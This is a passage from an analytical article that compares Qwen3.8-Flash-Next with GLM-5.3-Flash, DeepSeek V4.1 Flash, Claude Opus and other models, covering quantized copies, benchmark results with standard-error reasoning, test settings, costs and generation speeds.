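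Developers can also compress some parts more than others. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next FP6-INT8* describes a copy for two graphics cards with 64 GB each. The copy stores the routed experts at 6 bits, the large matrices that every token uses at 8 bits, and most of the rest at 16 bits. The experts take up about 91 GB, and the n-gram table stays in ordinary memory. The copy was made from Qwen's 8-bit release, so it keeps any errors from that compression.

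There is little measured evidence of how much quality these copies lose. SemiAnalysis quotes Qwen's statement that the official 8-bit copy's results are "nearly identical" to the original's, but the statement doesn't include any tests or margins. Unsloth advertises "superior accuracy" for its compression method, but this is a general claim about the method, not a score for Flash-Next on agentic work.

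Results on short questions would not settle the matter either, because small errors can add up over a long run. If compression caused one additional serious mistake in every 1,000 steps, a test of single answers would hardly detect it, but about 18% of 200-step runs ($1 - 0.999^{200}$) would contain at least one such mistake. The share of failed runs would be lower, because an agent can notice and correct some of its mistakes.

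If the original and the compressed copy got different results on 10% of tasks, a test would need about 1,000 tasks to distinguish a real loss of 2 points from chance. AutomationBench-AA comes fairly close with 657 tasks, but Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 and could reveal only a severe loss. Until someone runs such a test, the scores from Alibaba and Artificial Analysis are a reasonable guide to the 8-bit copy but a much less certain one to copies at 4 bits or fewer.

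## Comparison with other makers' mid-size models

On the day Alibaba released Flash-Next, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model at almost the same price. It scored higher than Flash-Next on DeepSWE 1.1 (63.4 to 58.7), NL2Repo-Bench (56.3 to 48.1) and GDPval-AA v2 (1773 to 1647). Two weeks later, DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, the successor to the DeepSeek model in Alibaba's table. It scored 74.2 on DeepSWE. Both models are much larger than Flash-Next and need far more memory.

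### Scores that can be compared

The table includes a score only if its test, test version and grading method match those of the other scores in the row. "Maker" means that the company measured and published its own model's score, and "AA" means that Artificial Analysis ran the test. Empty cells have no matching score. Harnesses and context limits can still differ within a row.

| | Measured by | Flash-Next | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
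|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | | 26 August | 26 August | 9 September |
| Total parameters | | 125B, plus 51B in n-gram embeddings | 320B | 552B |
| Active parameters | | 6B | 18B | 16B |
| Input | | text, images, video | text, images, video | text, images |
| Price per million input / output tokens | | $0.15 / $0.47 | $0.15 / $0.50 | $0.30 / $1.20 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | maker | 58.7 | 63.4 | 74.2 |
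| NL2Repo-Bench | maker | 48.1 | 56.3 | |
| Toolathlon Verified, pass@1 | maker | 73.5 | 78.4 | |
| Agents' Last Exam, pass@1 | maker | 24.3 | 26.3 | |
| GDPval-AA v2 | AA | 1647 | 1773 | 1632 |
| AA-Briefcase | AA | 1587 | | 1424 |
| AutomationBench-AA | AA | 56% | | 69% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AA | 25% | | 27% |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | AA | 80% | | 84% |
| Intelligence Index 4.3 | AA | 40 | | 40 |

Z.ai published most of its results as a chart. *Add evaluation results*, a proposed addition to the model's Hugging Face page, lists the chart's results as numbers. The Toolathlon score comes from Eden AI. The third-party results for DeepSeek's model come from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) 与 GLM-5.2 (max) 对比*.

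Z.ai does not label its 26.3 on Agents' Last Exam as a pass rate. It almost certainly is one, because if it were an average with partial credit, it would be only about half of Flash-Next's 51.2.

### What remains of a 4.7-point gap

The DeepSWE scores of Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash show how much can differ even when the version and the grading are the same. vcruz305, in *GLM-5.3-Flash-GGUF*, a compressed edition of the model, reproduces Z.ai's notes on its test settings. Unsloth's copy of Alibaba's card gives the settings for Flash-Next:

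| Setting | Flash-Next | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | mini-SWE-agent, the better of two | mini-SWE-agent |
| Context limit | 256K tokens | 400K tokens |
| Time limit | not given | 6 hours |
| Temperature / top_p | 1.0 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 1.0 |
| Reasoning effort | not given | not given |

The harness is the same, although picking the better of two results may have helped Flash-Next slightly. Both companies probably used the highest reasoning effort, since it is Flash-Next's default and Z.ai recommends it for its own model.

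The context limit is the most important difference. The 4.7-point gap is about five of the 113 tasks, so the limit could explain it if Flash-Next ran out of context on five tasks it could otherwise have solved. Alibaba has not published how many runs reached the limit. A higher limit might have helped less than expected, because Flash-Next becomes much worse at telling similar passages apart beyond 256K tokens.

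Chance could explain the gap as well. With one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.587 \times 0.413}{113} + \frac{0.634 \times 0.366}{113}} \approx 0.065,$$

or 6.5 points. Neither score matches a whole number of tasks, but both fit an average of three runs, with 199 and 215 successes in 339 attempts. Three runs could reduce the standard error to 3.7 points at best. The lead is therefore between 0.7 and 1.3 standard errors. For someone with no prior reason to favour either model, that would make GLM-5.3-Flash the better one on such tasks with a probability of roughly 77% to 90%, provided that the settings made no difference. The different context limits lower this probability by an unknown amount.

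### GLM-5.3-Flash on the other tests

GLM-5.3-Flash also leads in the four other rows where it has a score. On NL2Repo-Bench, it leads by 8.2 points, and the standard error is at most 6.9. To guard against cheating on this test, Alibaba blocked commands that tried to reach the original library, while Z.ai used fixed rules and an AI judge to catch unauthorised downloads. Z.ai also allowed a context of 1 million tokens and does not name its harness.

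Z.ai ran Toolathlon Verified on the benchmark's official service and averaged three runs, so its score of 78.4 is better documented than Flash-Next's 73.5. The 4.9-point difference is still smaller than its standard error of up to 5.8 points. The 2-point lead on Agents' Last Exam is a difference of three of the 150 public tasks.

GDPval-AA provides the best evidence, because Artificial Analysis ran both models. GLM-5.3-Flash leads Flash-Next by 126 rating points, which means that the judges would prefer its work about 67% of the time. Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash's rating in August and Flash-Next's dates from September, so the judges may have changed. Such changes can shift a rating, but probably not by 126 points. When Artificial Analysis moved from version 2 to version 2.1 of the test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating fell by only 32 points, to 1600, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek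 V4.1 Flash (Max)とGLM-5.3 (Max)*.

GLM-5.3-Flash is probably somewhat better than Flash-Next at coding and office work. No single maker-reported lead is convincing, but all of them are in the same direction as the outside result.

Business automation may be an exception. Z.ai reports a score of 48.8 for GLM-5.3-Flash on AutomationBench v1.0.6, but the table leaves this cell empty because Artificial Analysis uses private tasks. The older GLM-5.2 scored 26.2 on Z.ai's version and 28% on the private one. If the two versions are also about equally hard for GLM-5.3-Flash, it would score several points below Flash-Next's 56% on the private tasks, but one model is weak evidence for this estimate.

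Customers pay nearly the same price for GLM-5.3-Flash and Flash-Next, but the difference in size matters to people who run the models themselves. GLM-5.3-Flash uses three times as many parameters per token as Flash-Next. vcruz305's 4-bit copy of GLM-5.3-Flash takes up about 193 GB, while 4-bit copies of Flash-Next take up 94 to 111 GB. To fit GLM-5.3-Flash into 117 GB, vcruz305 had to compress it to 2.9 bits per parameter. The 2.9-bit copy generated 27 tokens per second on a small NVIDIA GB10 computer.

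vcruz305 points out that Z.ai's scores don't apply to these compressed copies. Someone with about 128 GB of memory would realistically choose between Flash-Next at 4 bits and GLM-5.3-Flash at fewer than 3. The heavier compression could easily erase GLM-5.3-Flash's lead of a few points.

### DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads Flash-Next by 15.5 points on DeepSWE, about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference. According to DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek tested the model in eight harnesses. It scored 74.2 in mini-SWE-agent, 72.6 in DeepSeek's own harness, 69.8 in Claude Code and 65.6 in OpenAI's Codex.

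DataNorth advises Codex users to expect the bottom of that range. This may be too pessimistic. If all eight harnesses were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 3 points, chance alone would typically put the best and worst about 8.5 points apart, and the best score would be about 4 points too high on average. Subtracting 4 points from DeepSeek's result would still leave its model 11 points ahead of Flash-Next.

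Vals AI, an outside evaluator, also found that V4.1 Flash improved on DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, the model in Alibaba's table. The newer model averaged 74.53% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 over three full runs, 7.5 points higher than the older one. Flash-Next was about level with the older model wherever Alibaba appeared to use DeepSeek's own figures, so V4.1 Flash is very likely ahead of Flash-Next in coding.

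However, the two models tie at 40 on the Intelligence Index. Flash-Next gains 1.2 index points on DeepSeek from its higher AA-Briefcase rating and loses 0.65 from DeepSeek's lead on AutomationBench-AA. Smaller differences on the other tests roughly cancel out.

Alibaba's own scores left open whether poor settings explained Flash-Next's large lead over the older DeepSeek model on JobBench. These two results from Artificial Analysis help answer that question, because it used the same harness for both models and found a similar split between document-based work and business software. Flash-Next leads by 163 rating points on AA-Briefcase and trails by 13 points on AutomationBench-AA, a gap almost five times its standard error.

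Flash-Next therefore seems strong in document-based work, though not on every test of it. Its 15-point lead on GDPval-AA gives an expected win rate of only 52%.

DeepSeek's model costs less per task, $0.27 to $0.37, despite its higher list prices:

| Cost per index task | Flash-Next | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 108,000 | 89,000 |
| Cost of output | $0.05 | $0.11 |
| All other costs | $0.32 | $0.16 |

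The likely reason is cached input, for which DeepSeek charges $0.006 per million tokens and Alibaba charges $0.016. Flash-Next is probably cheaper for short questions, which need little input. This would explain why the whole index, which includes thousands of them, cost $363 to run with Flash-Next and $477 with DeepSeek's model.

DeepSeek's service also generated 190 tokens per second, compared with 54 for Alibaba's. Generating the output for an average task took about 7 minutes with DeepSeek's model and 24 with Flash-Next. Customers who use hosted models for agentic work have little reason to choose Flash-Next over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, except for tasks that involve video or resemble those in AA-Briefcase. But on a private computer, Flash-Next needs less than a third as much memory as DeepSeek's model at the same precision.

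### GPT-5.6 and Gemini Flash

Few scores for closed models match those of Flash-Next. Eden AI describes a comparison by Z.ai that included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on Agents' Last Exam with 28.0 points, 3.7 more than Flash-Next. If both companies used the 150 public tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the gap is too small to show which model is better.

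GLM-5.3-Flash had the highest scores in Z.ai's comparison on Toolathlon Verified (78.4) and GDPval-AA v2 (1773). GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash therefore scored lower on both tests, but either could have scored above or below Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

Gemini 3.7 Flash led on AutomationBench v1.0.6 with a score of 52.3. Using the same rough conversion as for GLM-5.3-Flash, it would be slightly behind Flash-Next. Google has a newer version, Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the older model's result is weak evidence of how the newer one would perform.

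On version 4.1.1 of the index, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 52 at maximum effort, while Flash-Next probably scored 55.8. This lead of almost 4 points suggests that Flash-Next is the more capable model overall. The index also includes science and factual knowledge, so the lead may be larger or smaller on coding and agentic tasks alone.

### Models released since October

DeepSeek has updated V4.1 Flash without changing its architecture. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, dates the new weights to 17 October and recommends them over the September release. DeepSeek reports that the update raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 31.2 to 42.3 and shortened its answers.

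Artificial Analysis measured 27% for the September version, about 4 points less than DeepSeek's own figure. If that score rose by the same proportion as DeepSeek's, the updated model would score about 37%, compared with 25% for Flash-Next. The benchmark has only 66 tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but DeepSeek also reports a rise from 36.8 to 42.6 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. DeepSeek therefore probably now leads on the Intelligence Index, where it had been tied.

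Meta's low-cost model Muse Ember followed in November. Artificial Analysis gave it an index score of 36 in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...* (November 2026). This score isn't directly comparable with Flash-Next's 40, because Artificial Analysis had by then introduced version 5.0 of the index, on which scores are much lower. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, scored 57 on version 4.1.1 but only 28 on version 5.0.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*.

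Flash-Next was about one point behind GLM-5.3-Flash on version 4.1.1. If it stayed that close, it would score in the high twenties on version 5.0.2, well below Muse Ember. This estimate is rough because version 5.0.2 adds several tests, such as FrontierCode-AA 2.0 for software engineering and Terminal-Bench-Science for research work, and the two models may not do equally well on them.

GLM-5.3-Flash's 28 is still above the median of 23 for open-weight models of similar size. Flash-Next would probably also be above that median, although newer models have overtaken it. Alibaba's own Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December, is one of them if it matches Flash-Next with half the active parameters, as its developers claim.

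### Does Flash-Next beat Opus 4.6 and approach Opus 4.8?

凤凰网科技 and the financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported on 26 August that the new model outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 and came close to Claude Opus 4.8. They used the same wording, so the claim probably comes from Alibaba's announcement.

Opus 4.6 was about six months old at the time, and Anthropic had since released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. XLANG Lab had already tested Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0 in June.

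Alibaba's table supports the first half of the claim. Flash-Next leads Opus 4.6 on all seven coding and agentic tests for which Alibaba gives an Opus score. Its leads on NL2Repo-Bench (0.5 points) and SWE-bench Multilingual (3.5) could easily be due to chance. On SWE-bench Pro (9.1) and JobBench (19.1), the two models' scores probably come from different versions of the tasks or different harnesses, and CoWorkBench (5.7) is Alibaba's own test. ClawEval-MM (11.9 at pass@3) and AndroidWorld (22.5) provide better support, although Alibaba probably took the Opus scores for both from elsewhere.

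Outside agentic work, Flash-Next's largest leads are on visual tests and instruction following. In Unsloth's copy of the card, it is 14.6 points ahead on RealWorldQA, which tests understanding of everyday scenes, and 18.6 points ahead on CharXiv without the code tool. It also leads 81.3 to 62.5 on IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions. The two models are nearly level on GPQA Diamond's science questions, at 91.7 to 91.3.

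Opus 4.6 beats Flash-Next on only one test in the tables, Humanity's Last Exam, by 40.0 to 35.9. Alibaba gives no Opus score for six of the 13 coding and agentic tests, including DeepSWE, Toolathlon Verified and OSWorld 2.0. The claim that Flash-Next beats Opus 4.6 is plausible for agentic work and well supported for visual tasks, but not for expert knowledge.

Alibaba published no scores for Opus 4.8, so evidence for the second half of the claim has to come from other sources. Z.ai's model card for its larger model, *GLM-5.3*, includes Opus 4.8's DeepSWE score, and CodingFleet, a site that compares coding models, lists its SWE-bench Pro score. The other figures below come from evaluations already described:

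| Test | Flash-Next | Claude Opus 4.8 | Source of the Opus 4.8 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 58.7 | 58.0 | Z.ai |
| SWE-bench Pro | 62.5, on corrected tasks | 69.2 | CodingFleet |
| Toolathlon Verified | 73.5 | 76.2 | public leaderboard, cited by Anthropic |
| Agents' Last Exam, pass@1 | 24.3 | 15.8 or 25.7 | Sun and colleagues; DeepSeek |
| OSWorld 2.0, binary | 19.4 | 20.6 | XLANG Lab |
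| OSWorld 2.0, partial | 52.3 | 54.8 | XLANG Lab |

Flash-Next is within 3 points of Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE, Toolathlon Verified and OSWorld 2.0. On Agents' Last Exam, it is slightly behind or well ahead, depending on whose measurement of Opus is used. These results support the claim, although each comparison uses scores from different organisations.

The DeepSWE row needs particular caution because Z.ai's table also gives Qwen3.8-Max 56.6, slightly below Flash-Next, although Qwen3.8-Max has about 16 times as many active parameters. Either the test does not separate these models well or the larger ones ran under less favourable conditions that may also have lowered Opus 4.8's score.

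SWE-bench Pro is the main evidence against the claim. Opus 4.8 leads by 6.7 points, even though its score probably comes from the original tasks, including many that a correct solution could fail. The gap might be larger on Alibaba's corrected tasks. CodingFleet, the source of the Opus 4.8 score, is not ideal. It lists 88.8% for Opus 4.8 on LiveCodeBench, the same score Alibaba lists for Opus 4.6, so it may have copied the older model's figure. Its SWE-bench Pro score does not have this problem, because Opus 4.6 scored only 53.4 on that benchmark.

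Results on the Intelligence Index also suggest that Flash-Next is close to Opus 4.8. The Decoder said Qwen3.8-Max had caught up with Opus 4.8, and Flash-Next probably scored 55.8 on version 4.1.1, only slightly below Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 58 according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* and 56 according to The Decoder. It is therefore reasonable to call Flash-Next's agentic results close to Opus 4.8's, but saying the same of its results on repairing existing software would overstate them.
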